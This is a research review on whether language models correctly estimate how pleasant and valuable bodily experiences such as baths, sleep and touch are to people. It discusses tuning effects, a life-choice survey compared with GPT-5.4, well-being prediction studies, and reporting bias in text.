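No published study seems to have compared base and tuned models on how pleasant bodily experiences are. In the closest study, *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) found that safety tuning made three small open models attribute less of a mind to themselves and to animals, but not to humans. It also made their answers to survey questions about feelings less like people's. This suggests that tuning affects what a model says about its own feelings more than what it says about a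 person's. Abe and colleagues asked models which emotions they themselves felt most strongly, so tuning might have affected the answers. An easy test would be to ask the same models where a typical volunteer would feel something and see whether the match with people's answers improves.

Comparisons on other subjects show that tuning does not have one consistent effect:

- In *Instructed to Bias* (2023), tuned models usually showed stronger cognitive biases. The untuned models had almost no tendency to overvalue certain outcomes, with scores of 0.00 to 0.09, while the tuned ones scored 0.17 to 0.67.
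- *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) compared versions of Llama 2, a model from Meta. Tuning made the answers less sensitive to most of the changes in survey wording that sway people, but more sensitive to changes that should make no difference.
- *Whose Norms?* (2026) tested how models weigh personal preferences against cultural norms. Tuning moved Llama towards preferences and moved DeepSeek and Mistral towards norms.

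A finding about how Llama describes bodily experiences might not hold for Claude. Outsiders cannot check because Anthropic has not released an untuned version of Claude.

A tuned model can also inherit a bias from pre-training indirectly. To tune a chatbot, developers often use a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers people will prefer. They usually build it from a language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models built from different language models favoured different values, and that in some cases the differences remained after training on more than 630,000 human preferences. If text about food is too positive, a reward model may have learned the same bias and may favour answers that praise the brownie.

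### Changing only the state of the body

None of these studies varied the physical state of the person having the experience. Alliesthesia, the change in a sensation's pleasantness with the state of the body, makes such a test possible:

1. Write two descriptions that differ in one clause. In both, a woman gets into a bath at 40 °C. In one she has just spent two hours in sleet, and in the other she has just finished a shift in a hot kitchen.
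2. Put volunteers into each state, within safe limits, and have them rate the bath from 1 to 9 while they are in it.
3. Ask the model to predict the woman's rating, and make clear that the question is not about the model's own feelings.
4. Subtract the rating in the hot state from the rating in the cold state, for people and for the model.

Suppose people rate the bath 7 when they are cold and 3 when they are hot, a difference of 4. A model that is always one point too positive would predict 8 and 4. The difference is still 4, so the bias cancels out, as long as the top of the scale doesn't limit the scores. A model that has learned only that people like baths might predict 7 and 6. It would be right about the cold woman but fail the test, because its predictions differ by only 1.

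The same design would improve the brownie study. The recipe would stay the same, but one taster would have missed lunch and the other would have just eaten three brownies.

A model would probably pass the version with the sleet. Harder versions could replace the bath with the cold-store workers' warm-water suit, or leave the model to infer that the woman is cold, for instance by mentioning only that she works in a cold store. Researchers could also vary how long she has been in the cold, to see whether the predicted pleasure grows by as much as it does in people. They should also include a detail that ought to make no difference, such as the colour of her coat, to check whether the model changes its answer whenever the description changes.

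If the model fails, the researchers can state that her body temperature is below normal and ask again. A better answer would suggest that the model had learned how cold affects pleasure but had not inferred that she was cold. If the answer is no better, the model may never have learned the connection from text, or may be unable to use it.

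## Do language models weigh bodily goods against other goods as people do?

A model that correctly predicts how pleasant a shivering woman will find a bath may still be wrong about whether she would miss dinner for it. To test this, researchers have to study choices in which people give up one good to get another. The most thorough comparison of how people and a language model make such choices is about entire lives, of which a bath or a nap would be a very small part.

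### Choosing between two lives

Abdel Haq and colleagues began with 28 life stories, half about women and half about men. A research assistant wrote them by early November 2022, before language models were in wide use, and the economists edited them later. The stories are usually three to five paragraphs long and end with the person's death. In one, a musician called Mia grows up poor in Tennessee, tours with her brothers in a folk band, spends much of her earnings on cowboy boots, never marries, and dies of meningitis.

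The stories are templates. For each choice, the economists randomly varied five details:

- annual household income, from two-thirds to four-thirds of a typical figure for the person's occupation;
- age at death, from 60 to 90;
- year of death, and therefore year of birth;
- whether the story mentioned hardship at work, such as stress or irregular hours;
- whether it mentioned good health before the final illness.

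Because these details varied at random, the economists could separate the effect of, say, Mia's income from the effect of everything else in her life.

In spring 2025, American volunteers read pairs of stories and answered "Which life would you prefer for yourself?" Each person judged six pairs, and many judged six more about four weeks later, including one pair they had already seen. The main analysis used 29,748 choices by 2,907 people, weighted to resemble the US adult population. The economists then gave the same pairs to GPT-5.4, OpenAI's most advanced model at the time, and told it to answer as an adult American. They ran a direct version, in which it had to reply with a single letter, A or B, and a reasoned version, in which it could think first.

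GPT-5.4 could hardly have learned the answers from published results. The survey's registration, *Living Large or Long* (2025), went online in March 2025, but the economists had not published the stories or the findings when they tested the model.

### How often GPT-5.4 agreed with people

Two people who saw the same pair of lives chose the same one about 61% of the time, a correlation of 0.22. The correlation here is roughly the share of cases in which they agreed minus the share in which they disagreed. GPT-5.4 agreed with a person about 66% of the time when it answered directly (a correlation of 0.33) and about 68% when it reasoned (0.36). Its choices were therefore a better guide to which life a person would choose than another person's choices were.

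One reason is that people are inconsistent. When they saw the same pair again, they chose the same life only 74% of the time, while GPT-5.4 did so more than 90% of the time. People also want different things, which favours a model that follows the majority, just as it favoured GPT-4 in ratings of touch. Abdel Haq and colleagues separated these effects as follows:

1. Assume that people answer at random some of the time and otherwise follow a settled preference. If *r* is the share of random answers, a person's two answers to the same question will correlate at (1 − *r*)². The actual figure was 0.489, so *r* is 1 − √0.489, or about 0.30.
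2. Different people's answers correlate less than this because their preferences differ. The size of the drop implies that, in an average pair, about 80% of people really prefer one life and 20% the other.
3. A model that always knew the majority's preference, and was as consistent as GPT-5.4, would correlate with people at about 0.38.
4. GPT-5.4's direct answers reached 0.326, which is 86% of the maximum. The economists therefore estimate that it correctly infers the majority's preference in 86% of pairs. For reasoned answers the estimate is 92%.

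The margins of error are wide, and for direct answers the true figure could be anywhere from about 63% to 100%.

A model might do this well just by choosing whichever story sounds nicer. People who regard language models as "stochastic parrots", which mimic statistical patterns in text, would expect them to do something like that. Getting the size of a preference right is harder. The economists therefore estimated how much people valued everything in each template apart from the five varied details, and expressed this value in terms of income. A valuation of 0.5 means people like a life as much as they would like the average one with about 65% more income. The economists did the same for GPT-5.4 and plotted its 28 valuations against the human ones.

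For direct answers, the slope of the line was 1.00, and the human valuations accounted for 84% of the variation in the model's. The exact match is probably luck, as the economists admit, since the margin of error runs from about 0.6 to 1.4. For reasoned answers, the slope was 1.28 and the human valuations accounted for 58% of the variation. Even so, if the model had learned only which lives sound appealing, there would be no particular reason for its valuations to be on the same scale as people's. This is the best evidence so far that a model trained largely on text can learn how much different goods matter, at least when they are described together in a life story.

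### Calculating a trade-off

The economists also estimated how strongly each varied detail affected the choices. In this table the human figures are all set to 1, so a figure of 2 would mean that the model's choices responded twice as strongly as people's:

| Detail | People | GPT-5.4, direct | GPT-5.4, reasoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1.00 | 1.27 | 0.89 |
| Length of life | 1.00 | 1.84 | 2.02 |
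| Hardship at work | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.56 |
| Good health | 1.00 | 4.69 | 3.59 |

These figures are not yet trade-offs, because someone who answers carelessly responds less to everything. If a fifth of people chose at random, all the human figures would be 20% too low, but the ratio between any two of them would stay the same. Dividing by the income figure therefore removes the effect of carelessness. For GPT-5.4's direct answers:

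length of life: 1.84 ÷ 1.27 = 1.45

hardship at work: 0.87 ÷ 1.27 = 0.69

Measured in income, GPT-5.4 valued a longer life about 45% more than people did and avoiding hardship at work about 31% less.

Abdel Haq and colleagues point out that neither difference is statistically significant, though both miss significance only narrowly. The gap could be anywhere from about −2% to +91% for length of life, and from about −66% to +3% for hardship. These ranges are consistent with the model weighing both goods as people do, but also with it being badly wrong about a job that pays well but shortens lives. The direct answers were roughly right, and it would take a larger survey to show more than that.

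For the reasoned answers, the same division gives 2.27 (2.02 ÷ 0.89) for length of life and 1.75 (1.56 ÷ 0.89) for hardship. The length-of-life figure clearly differs from the human value.

### Why reasoning made the trade-offs worse

Reasoning made GPT-5.4 better at predicting which life a person would choose, but worse at reproducing how people trade one good for another. The economists tentatively suggest that reasoning directs the model towards the most striking features of a story, which helps it predict the choice. But income and lifespan appear in every story and differ only in amount, and weighing amounts may depend more on intuition than on deliberation. The published summaries of GPT-5.4's reasoning read like lists of pros and cons, such as a stable marriage, a failed adoption and stress.

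The figures in the table support part of this explanation. When GPT-5.4 reasoned, its response to hardship nearly doubled, while its response to income fell by 30%. A sentence about hardship is either in the story or not, so it easily gets onto a list, whereas a moderate difference in income may not. The weaker response to income also inflates every other valuation, because each is divided by it. If the response to income had stayed at 1.27, the reasoned valuation of a longer life would have been 2.02 ÷ 1.27, or 1.59, which is not much higher than the direct valuation. The explanation works for income but not for length of life, which also appears in every story and differs only in amount, yet the response to it rose slightly.

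Results from six older or smaller OpenAI models are mixed. Two of them also reason before answering, and both overvalued avoiding hardship, o3 by 76% and o4-mini by 65%. The models that answered directly ranged from undervaluing it by 45% to overvaluing it by 34%. Each estimate is imprecise, but all three sets of reasoned answers overvalued it. The older GPT-4o came closer to people than GPT-5.4 did on both trade-offs, although it was worse at predicting individual choices. Newer models therefore do not necessarily weigh goods more like people do.

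Direct answers had their own weakness, because they depended partly on which story came first. This effect was about five times as strong in GPT-5.4 as in people, and in the opposite direction. The economists corrected for it in their estimates, but someone who asks a chatbot to choose between a nap and a walk would not normally ask again with the order reversed.

### What the stories leave out about the body

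Besides length of life, the only bodily good the economists varied was good health, and it had no reliable effect on people's choices, since the estimated effect was smaller than its standard error. GPT-5.4's response was 4.7 times the human estimate, but that comparison means little because the true human effect could easily be zero. If the true effect is as small as the estimate, a survey would need more than 220,000 choices, about seven and a half times as many, to distinguish it from zero. The effect of a sentence about nightly baths would probably be even harder to measure.

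The good-health sentences also mix several goods. One describes a couple who spent their free Saturday mornings "staying in shape by mountain biking", and another says that Mia took care of herself and was seldom ill. Someone who preferred the cyclists' life might have been drawn to the exercise, the fitness, the time together or the mountains. Elsewhere in the same story, the husband finds that biking in the crisp mountain air refreshes his soul, which describes the pleasure of movement fairly well. The economists varied the number of such sentences participants saw, but they added or removed them in both stories of a pair, so the choices do not show how much anyone valued the ride. They also did not vary touch, food or rest separately.

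The model's success is also limited to the average American. The economists told it each respondent's age, gender, marital status and number of children, and in another version added the person's answers to eight questions about their attitudes, including whether they would rather die than live with debilitating pain. None of this improved the predictions overall. A model may therefore know roughly what people in general would give up to avoid pain, but advise a particular person no better after they explain how much they dread it.

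Tuning may also have contributed to these results. The economists tested only tuned models, and they list how much tuning contributed as a question for future research.

### Predicting how satisfied people are

In *Simulating human well-being with large language models*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could predict how satisfied people are with their own lives, rather than which life they would choose on paper. They turned World Values Survey answers from 64,000 people, 1,000 in each of 64 countries, into short written profiles covering income, health, employment, religion and other characteristics. GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B then predicted each person's life satisfaction from 0 to 10.

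The preprint *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being—But Not Equally Everywhere* (2025) reports that the models' predictions were wrong by 1.57 to 1.80 points on average, compared with 1.37 for an ordinary statistical regression. The largest difference, 0.43 points, is about the size of the effect of marriage or unemployment. The regression had an important advantage because the researchers had fitted it to the satisfaction scores of other people in the same survey, while the models had only the profiles and what they had learned in training.

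The pattern of errors is more informative than their size. Pataranutaporn and colleagues estimated how much each characteristic counted in people's own reports, and then how much it counted in the models' predictions:

| Characteristic | Weight in the models' predictions |
|---|---|
| Poor health | Too large |
| Unemployment | Too large |
| Education | Too large, except in Claude's |
| Income | Too small |
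| Feeling free to run one's own life | Too small |

All four models expected unhealthy people to be less satisfied than those people said they were. The researchers think the models make such errors because they follow associations in language. For example, public discussion often treats education as a mark of success, but educated people are only slightly more satisfied than less educated people who have the same income, job and marital status.

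To test this explanation, the researchers gave the models fabricated research papers claiming, for example, that people who listen to unicorn voices are more satisfied and people with a dinosaur companion are less so. They then asked the models how satisfied people would be if they had habits worded somewhere between the two, such as befriending creatures that speak in riddles. The predictions of GPT, Gemma and Llama shifted gradually from one extreme to the other, while Claude's moved much less. The researchers conclude that models rely more on how similar the words are than on understanding the concepts. However, a person who had read only those papers might also guess that riddling creatures are a bit like unicorns, so the experiment is weak evidence about how models treat something as familiar as illness.

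The models also underestimated differences between countries. After adjustment for income, health and other characteristics, countries' average satisfaction ranged from 2.1 points below the American level to 1.0 above it, while the models' predictions mostly stayed within half a point of that level. Higher income was associated with a larger gain in satisfaction in poorer countries than in richer ones, but the models predicted nearly the same gain in both. The life-story experiment included only Americans, so its results don't show what a family in Ethiopia, for example, would give up for a warm room.

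### Predicting what a change will do

A model can match people's answers closely and still be wrong about what would change them. Suppose the manager of a cold store is considering hot baths for the night shift. Workers without baths rate their evenings at 60 out of 100 on average, and similar workers with baths rate theirs at 62. A model predicts 58 and 66. These predictions are off by only 2 and 4 points, so the model's descriptive accuracy looks good. But it predicts that the baths will raise ratings by 8 points when they raise them by only 2, so its causal accuracy is poor.

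In *When simulations look right but causal effects go wrong*, Li and Ji (2026) measured both kinds of accuracy with data from a large climate experiment. Researchers had randomly assigned 59,508 people in 62 countries to one of 11 short messages or exercises, or to none. Li and Ji gave three small models each person's profile and the text of any message or exercise the person had received. The models predicted the person's beliefs about climate change, their support for climate policies, and how much work they would do to have trees planted.

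The models' average predictions for beliefs and policy support in each country were usually within a few points of the truth, but their errors in predicting the effects of the messages and exercises averaged about 9 points across the three outcomes, roughly twice those of a regression. Showing the models the answers of six similar people generally made their descriptions more accurate, but it increased the error in Claude's predicted effects on tree planting from 8.4 points to 44.2. Accuracy in describing people and accuracy in predicting effects were also mismatched in two other climate experiments.

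The size of the errors depended on how an intervention worked. For GPT-4o mini, the average overestimates were:

| What the intervention did | Effect on beliefs | Effect on policy support |
|---|---|---|
| Had people imagine or feel something, for instance by writing a letter as their future self | 10.1 points | 6.2 points |
| Gave reasons, such as the scientific consensus | 8.1 points | 5.5 points |
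| Appealed to social norms or group values | 3.3 points | 3.8 points |

Li and Ji suggest that people draw on their own experience when they imagine something, and that the text given to the model lacks this experience. The table fits their suggestion, although the difference between the first two rows is small and the clearest contrast is with social norms. A simpler possible reason is that the people who wrote letters spent time composing them, whereas the models were given the instructions and produced ratings immediately. If a lack of lived experience explains the errors, models should also struggle to predict the effects of a hot bath, which changes how people feel almost entirely through experience.

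GPT-4o mini also greatly overestimated how much people act on their opinions. Belief in climate change and work done for trees correlated at 0.11 in the human data but at 0.39 in the model's predictions. Many people say that nothing is more precious than a good night's sleep and then stay up late watching television. A model that made the same mistake about sleep would overestimate what these people will give up for it.

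All three studies tested GPT-4o mini. In the life-story experiment, it undervalued a longer life by 72% and inferred the majority's preference less often than GPT-5.4 did, so some of the failures in the other two studies may be due to the use of small models. But the life-story experiment may have been unusually easy for a model trained on text, because its human participants also only read text.

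### Imagined and lived valuations of health

None of those readers had lived either of the lives they were comparing. *Interpretations of utility and their implications for the valuation of health* (Dolan and Kahneman, 2008) explains why this matters by distinguishing two senses in which economists use "utility". Decision utility is how much people prefer or want an outcome, and experienced utility is how good or bad it feels when it happens. The distinction resembles Berridge's between wanting and liking. Dolan and Kahneman argue that decision utility is unlikely to reveal much about experience, and that economists should measure experience more directly.

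Health economists have usually relied on decision utility. In the time trade-off method, members of the public imagine spending ten years in some state of health, such as moderate pain with difficulty walking, and say how many years in full health would be just as good. If they say eight, the state has a value of 8 ÷ 10, or 0.8. Multiplying this value by the number of years someone spends in the state gives quality-adjusted life years, which health services use to compare treatments.

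Dolan (2011), in *Using Happiness to Value Health*, argues that people asked to value health conditions often imagine them inaccurately. Asked to value walking with a cane, they can hardly avoid picturing themselves thinking about the cane most of the time, but people who use a cane seldom think about it, especially once they are used to it. Dolan also thinks that the answers partly reflect fear of illness. As a result, the public overestimates how bad many conditions are, though not all of them. In a related observation, called the disability paradox, many people with serious disabilities report a good quality of life, which surprises people without those disabilities.

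The two kinds of valuation also rank health problems differently. When people imagine risking death or giving up years of life for better health, physical functioning and pain count as much as mental health, and sometimes more. In the British and American happiness surveys that Dolan analysed, happiness was linked more strongly to mental health and vitality than to physical functioning and pain. Vitality, which means having energy and zest for life, is one of the few things measured in this field that is close to being well rested. But the EQ-5D, the questionnaire that the body assessing treatments for England's health service recommended at the time, covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and mood, but not vitality.

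Dolan's comparison probably exaggerates the importance of mental health somewhat, because questions about mood and questions about happiness overlap. He calls for more research into why the two rankings differ. Asking patients for their preferences would not be enough either. A man who walks with a cane and imagines walking without one will picture himself enjoying his new freedom, although he would soon take it for granted.

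The models in the 64-country study exaggerated how dissatisfied unhealthy people are, as the public does. They may have learned this from healthy people's writing about illness. But the models also exaggerated the effect of unemployment, so they may just exaggerate the effect of anything that sounds bad.

### Which valuation a model should match

The right standard for judging a prediction depends on what the prediction is for. Someone who wants to know whether workers will accept a dangerous job needs to predict their choice, including the effect of any mistakes they make about what the job will be like. A woman who is about to lose the use of her legs would be helped more by reports from people who lost the use of theirs several years ago. Dolan's argument is about public spending, and he accepts that preferences matter much more in people's private decisions.

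People care about more than experience, whichever theory of wellbeing is correct. *What Do People Want?*, a study of stated preferences over many aspects of wellbeing, suggests that current theories may put too much emphasis on happiness and life satisfaction and too little on more concrete parts of life. Kahneman also came to favour more than one measure. In a lecture summarised in *QALYs versus Experience* (2008), published by the Office of Health Economics, a British research organisation, he said there were reasonable grounds for measuring both kinds of utility and for consulting both patients and the public.

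Abdel Haq and colleagues add that people's behaviour is an imperfect guide to what they value, because temptation and inattention affect it. They think writing may sometimes be more informative, and mention obituaries and online discussions of career regret. Much of this writing looks back on a life or a decision, so the text that models learn from contains valuations of experiences people have had as well as ones they imagine. But their experiment tested only valuations of imagined experiences, because it asked which life a reader would prefer.

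Researchers could test whether a model distinguishes the two valuations by asking it how many of ten years with a cane the public would give up to walk normally, and how happy people with canes say they are. A model that has learned both valuations should show a gap between them for the conditions where people show one, and no gap for the others. For a bath, the equivalent questions would be how much a walker still out in the sleet would pay for one, and how good she says it is ten minutes after getting in.

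## How much of the worth of touch and rest gets into text?

A model can learn how good a bath feels to someone who has just come in from the sleet only if people write about such baths, or about something that implies it. People seldom write about an ordinary bath, a night's sleep, a hand on the shoulder or ten minutes with their feet up. These are some of the most common good things in life, and a model that depends on text may badly misjudge how often they happen and how much they matter.

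In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, Gordon and Van Durme (2013) counted words and phrases in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. Some of their counts were:

| Word or phrase | Times it appeared |
|---|---|
| Murdered | 2,843,529 |
| Breathed | 725,034 |
| Hugged | 610,040 |
| Was late | 368,922 |
| Was on time | 23,997 |

If these counts reflected what people do, murder would be nearly five times as common as hugging, and people would be late 15 times as often as they are on time. The counts are crude and leave out, for example, people who "held" or "cuddled" each other, but no plausible correction would bring the figures for murder and hugging near their true proportions.

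Cyc, a large database of common-sense knowledge, once made this kind of mistake. It inferred that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because all the people from that period in its records were.

### Why people leave out what everybody knows

The philosopher Paul Grice argued that people in conversation give as much information as the listener needs and no more, which he called the maxim of quantity. Gordon and Van Durme use it to explain reporting bias. People don't usually mention "a man with two legs", because listeners assume that already, but they do mention a man with one. Similarly, if someone said "I slept last night" at breakfast, their family would probably look for a hidden meaning, such as that the baby had finally slept through.

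People also choose topics that interest their listeners, which helps explain the count for murder. The more they value something, the more likely they are to report it, even when it is unsurprising. Gordon and Van Durme give the example of a forest fire, where reports mention the homes destroyed and the people hurt but seldom the number of deer killed.

If people write more about what they value, touch and rest should appear in text often. But both are so familiar that people rarely need to mention them. Which tendency is stronger probably depends on whether the thing they value is under threat. Reporters write about homes that have burned, for example, though the owners valued them just as much before the fire. Similarly, most people may write about sleep only when they can't sleep.

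### Mentions, frequency and worth

A simple model separates how often something happens from how often people write about it:

mentions = number of times it happens × chance that someone writes about it each time

Suppose that a woman sleeps 365 nights a year and writes about one night in 1,000. She also takes two holidays a year and writes about half of them. These figures are invented. Her expected mentions per year are:

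sleep: 365 × 0.001 = 0.365

holidays: 2 × 0.5 = 1

She sleeps more than 180 times as often as she goes on holiday, but writes about sleep roughly a third as often. Anyone who knew how likely she was to write about each could recover the true numbers by division (0.365 ÷ 0.001 = 365), but nobody can work out those chances from her writing alone.

In this example, a holiday is 500 times as likely as a night's sleep to get a mention. Real differences can be much larger. Gordon and Van Durme compared the number of crashes in the United States in 2006 with the number of times phrases such as "car crash" and "plane accident" appeared in their web text. Dividing the mentions by the crashes gives the last column:

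| Vehicle | Crashes | Mentions | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Aeroplane | 83 | 603,933 | 7,276 |

The mentions include crashes from other years and countries, and fictional ones, so the last column does not give the chance that someone writes about a particular crash. The column is still useful for comparing vehicles. Plane crashes get about 18,000 times as many mentions as car crashes, relative to how often they happen.

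The formula leaves out worth. Suppose that a night's sleep is worth 1 unit to the woman and a holiday is worth 50. Over the year, her sleep is worth 365 units and her two holidays are worth 100. A model that ranked them by mentions would wrongly place holidays above sleep in total worth for the year, although a single holiday is worth much more to her than a single night's sleep.

The occasions people write about may also be atypical. Suppose ten of her 365 nights are bad, and she writes about one bad night in 50. She then mentions bad nights 0.2 times a year, which leaves 0.165 mentions for the 355 good nights. Bad nights are fewer than 3% of all her nights but 55% of the nights she writes about.

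### What a sentence about a bad night reveals

To predict the next word well, a language model has to use what sentences mean, so these sums matter less than they would if it learned about the world only by counting topics. Gordon and Van Durme point out that "I hadn't slept in days" implies that people normally sleep at least once a day. A reader can infer this even though the writer hasn't described an ordinary night. Similarly, "Both my legs hurt" implies that people normally have two legs.

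Gordon and Schubert (2012) had already applied this idea in *Using Textual Patterns to Learn Expected Event Frequencies*. They used simple sentence patterns to collect facts about how often people do ordinary things, such as go to sleep, eat a sandwich or get married. A modern language model can presumably learn far more patterns than anyone could list by hand.

Such sentences can also show how much the writer values something. A father who writes that he would pay anything for six unbroken hours shows how much he values sleep, as well as how often he gets it. The woman's complaints about her ten bad nights are therefore useful evidence about the value of the other 355, and it may not matter much that she hardly ever mentions those.

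This is a good reply to the worry about frequency, and it also explains how a model could learn that sleep is good, but it is less convincing about how good sleep is. The father is exhausted when he writes, so his offer shows what sleep is worth to an exhausted person, while a rested person might give up an hour of it to watch a film. A lack of sleep is also hard to overlook, whereas someone who is lonely and seldom touched may feel low without connecting it with touch, and so never write a sentence from which a model could learn what a hug is worth.

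Gordon and Van Durme are also cautious, noting that even phrases that merely identify something refer more often to a "plane that crashed" than to a "plane that landed". They also think that some basic knowledge hardly ever gets into text, because people have it from birth or learn it before they can speak. One of their examples is that people do things to get pleasure and avoid suffering. Philosophers have written that down many times, but more specific knowledge, such as how much better it feels to lie down than to sit, may hardly ever be written down.

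### Whether larger models make up for what people omit

Researchers have tested whether models overcome reporting bias, mostly with colours and photographs. In books, "green banana" is more common than "yellow banana", because a writer has little reason to mention that a banana is yellow. In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) compared people's answers about the colours of 521 common objects with those of language models. The models' answers were closer to the skewed pattern in text than to people's answers. Models that had also trained on images did better.

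A year later, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, repeated the test with much larger models trained on text alone. Choosing the colour that appears most often beside an object's name in books gives the right answer for 36.3% of the objects. The largest version of Google's PaLM, after seeing five worked examples, was right for 64.9%. For objects with one typical colour, such as carrots, the book counts were right for 43.9% and PaLM for 80.8%. Larger versions of PaLM gave answers that agreed more with people's and slightly less with the book counts.

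Liu and colleagues acknowledge the less impressive possibility that a larger model memorises longer passages that state the colour. Either way, these models learned a fact from text even though the text's most obvious statistics suggest otherwise.

Larger models have had less success with photographs and their captions. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, note that someone who posts a picture of a crowd is more likely to write "at the game today!" than that it shows 37 people standing behind a field. They studied four things that captions tend to omit: where objects are, how many there are, what is absent, and what happened before or after. Of about two billion web captions, only about 0.1% described where objects were in relation to each other.

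Kamath and colleagues then tested 32 versions of OpenCLIP, a model that matches images with captions. The versions differed in size and amount of training. More computing power improved counting, but so slowly that reaching human performance would take several orders of magnitude more. It helped very little with absence and not at all with position or time. The best commercial models did much better. OpenAI's o1 scored 97.6% on position, but only 64.7% on absence. The companies have not published their training data, so the improvement could come from the models' size or from captions collected on purpose. All the models date from 2024 or earlier.

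In the most useful experiment for thinking about touch and rest, Kamath and colleagues had people write captions for the same 100 photographs under different instructions. With ordinary instructions, 2% of the captions described something absent and 2% described what came before or after. When the instructions asked for these things, the figures rose to 52% and 44%. Writing longer captions did not produce this increase unless people were told what to include. People had therefore left these things out because nobody needed them, not because they are hard to put into words.

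Extra training on what captions omit may help a model. Kamath and colleagues trained one model on about 26,000 more examples, 39% of which involved counting, and its counting score rose from 49.8% to 54.4%. The same number of ordinary examples raised it only to 50.7%. The researchers also found that captions written by a language model have similar omissions, so developers can't fill the gaps just by having models write more text.

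The results for colours and captions are compatible. Ripe bananas are nearly all yellow, so a clue about one banana's colour helps with the others. The number of people in a photograph is specific to that photograph, so if the caption omits it, no other text will supply it. The general value of sleep seems more like the colour of bananas, since millions of writers have given clues to it. How good one person's nap was on a given afternoon is more like the number of people in a photograph. If this comparison holds, large models have probably learned that sleep matters a great deal to people, but may be worse at judging how much a particular rest is worth. This is only an inference, because the experiments did not involve touch or rest.

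A version of the caption experiment could test why people leave touch and rest out of what they write. Researchers could ask people to describe the previous evening, and ask half of them to include any moments of touch or rest. If that half readily wrote about a head on their shoulder or the relief of taking off their shoes, people usually leave such moments out because they are too ordinary to mention. If they struggled, the moments may be hard to describe.

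### Words for touch in twenty languages

Some sensations do seem harder to describe than others, at least in English. Majid, Roberts and colleagues (2018), in *Differential coding of perception in the world's languages*, tested this by having 313 people, who between them used 20 languages, name colours, shapes, sounds, textures, tastes and smells. If speakers of a language mostly give the same name to a stimulus, the language has an established way to describe it. The researchers measured agreement with

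*D* = Σ*n*(*n* − 1) ÷ (*N*(*N* − 1))

where *N* is the total number of descriptions of a stimulus, *n* is the number of people who gave a particular description, and Σ means adding up the results for all the different descriptions. *D* is the chance that two people picked at random used the same description. Suppose that ten people feel a piece of sandpaper, and six call it "rough", three "scratchy" and one "grainy". Then

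*D* = (6 × 5 + 3 × 2 + 1 × 0) ÷ (10 × 9) = 0.4

If all ten had said "rough", *D* would be 1.

English speakers agreed well on what to call colours, shapes and sounds, but poorly on touch, taste and smell. This matches an old Western belief that sight and hearing are clearer and more objective than the other senses. The other languages did not fit this pattern. Speakers of Farsi and Lao agreed completely on what to call each taste. In Umpila, an Australian language whose speakers are traditionally hunter-gatherers, people agreed more about smells than about anything else. The 20 languages produced 13 different rankings. Across all the languages combined, people agreed most about colour and taste, less about shape, sound and touch, and least about smell.

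So touch can be described, and the poor English result seems to come from the language and culture of English speakers. The linguist Charles Hockett, quoted in *Culture shapes how we describe facial expressions*, observed that languages differ less in what people can say than in what is easy to say. A model that learns mainly from English may learn less about touch than it could from some other languages.

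But this experiment covers only a small part of touch. The participants touched ten materials in a booklet, such as felt, rubber and plastic. The experiment did not include hugs, stroking, warmth, tiredness or the relief of lying down. Only about 3% of descriptions were evaluations such as "nice" or "horrible", which is unsurprising because the researchers asked what the texture was, not whether people liked it.

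People can also write about a sensation that has no agreed name. They can compare a massage to kneading dough, or say that they fell asleep halfway through. GPT-4 rates words for touch much as people do, so English text evidently contains a good deal about touch, even though English speakers have trouble naming textures.

### Touch in experiments and in writing

To judge how much text leaves out, researchers need a measure of the worth of touch that does not depend on how often people mention it. Experiments provide one, although most measure health. In *A systematic review and multivariate meta-analysis*, Packheiser, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) combined 137 studies that compared people who received touch with people who did not. They expressed the benefit as Hedges' *g*, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores.

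For adults, *g* was 0.52. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person who received touch did better than about 70% of those who didn't. The benefit was larger for pain (0.69) and for anxiety at the time (0.64), and smaller for sleep and heart rate. For newborns, the overall *g* was 0.56.

The real benefits may be somewhat smaller than reported. Small studies tended to report larger effects, which often happens when studies with disappointing results go unpublished. Few were large enough to detect an effect of this size reliably. People also always know whether someone is touching them, so their expectations could have affected what they reported. Still, the evidence that touch helps people is substantial.

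The review is less informative about why people want to be touched. In adults, touch from a partner, relative or friend had almost the same benefit as touch from a health professional (0.51 compared with 0.50). Few people would accept a physiotherapist's massage as a substitute for being held by their partner, so these health measures must miss something people care about. Other comparisons do show some of it. Touch from objects and robots was about as good for physical health as touch from people, but less good for mental health (0.34 compared with 0.58). Newborns also benefited more from a parent's touch than from a stranger's.

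The studies mostly tested massage for adults and, for newborns, kangaroo care, in which a parent holds the baby against bare skin. Both are easy to deliver in fixed sessions and compare with no treatment. Leaning against someone on the sofa would be much harder to test in a trial. A model that learned about touch from this research would therefore be trained on far more text about massage than about everyday touch, and mainly on effects on pain, anxiety and stress hormones. These benefits are real, but they can act as articulate proxies, meaning that they are easy to describe and so stand in for the worth of the touch itself. A stroke at the speed to which C-tactile fibres respond most strongly is pleasant whether or not it improves anyone's health.

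### Sleep, mood and rest

Experiments on sleep suggest another reason why a good can be missing from text. According to *The new science of sleep*, meta-analyses have found that losing sleep reduces positive feelings (*g* = 0.94, 25 studies) about twice as much as it increases negative mood (*g* = 0.45, 55 studies). People who have slept badly are less happy, excited and energetic, and they get less pleasure from things they normally enjoy.

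Milder sleep loss produced a similar pattern. In *Mild to moderate partial sleep deprivation is associated with increased impulsivity*, volunteers sleeping at home got one and a half to two hours less sleep than usual for up to three nights. Their positive feelings declined steadily over five visits, but their negative feelings did not change significantly.

These volunteers lost about as much sleep as many people do in a busy week. If the results apply to everyday life, much of the worth of sleep is that it helps people enjoy everything else. A woman who has slept too little may find a party dull and the food ordinary without feeling miserable. She has no obvious complaint to write down, and if she writes about the evening, she may well blame the party. A model trained on her account might learn nothing about sleep from it. People with severe insomnia, however, know what is wrong and say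 so.

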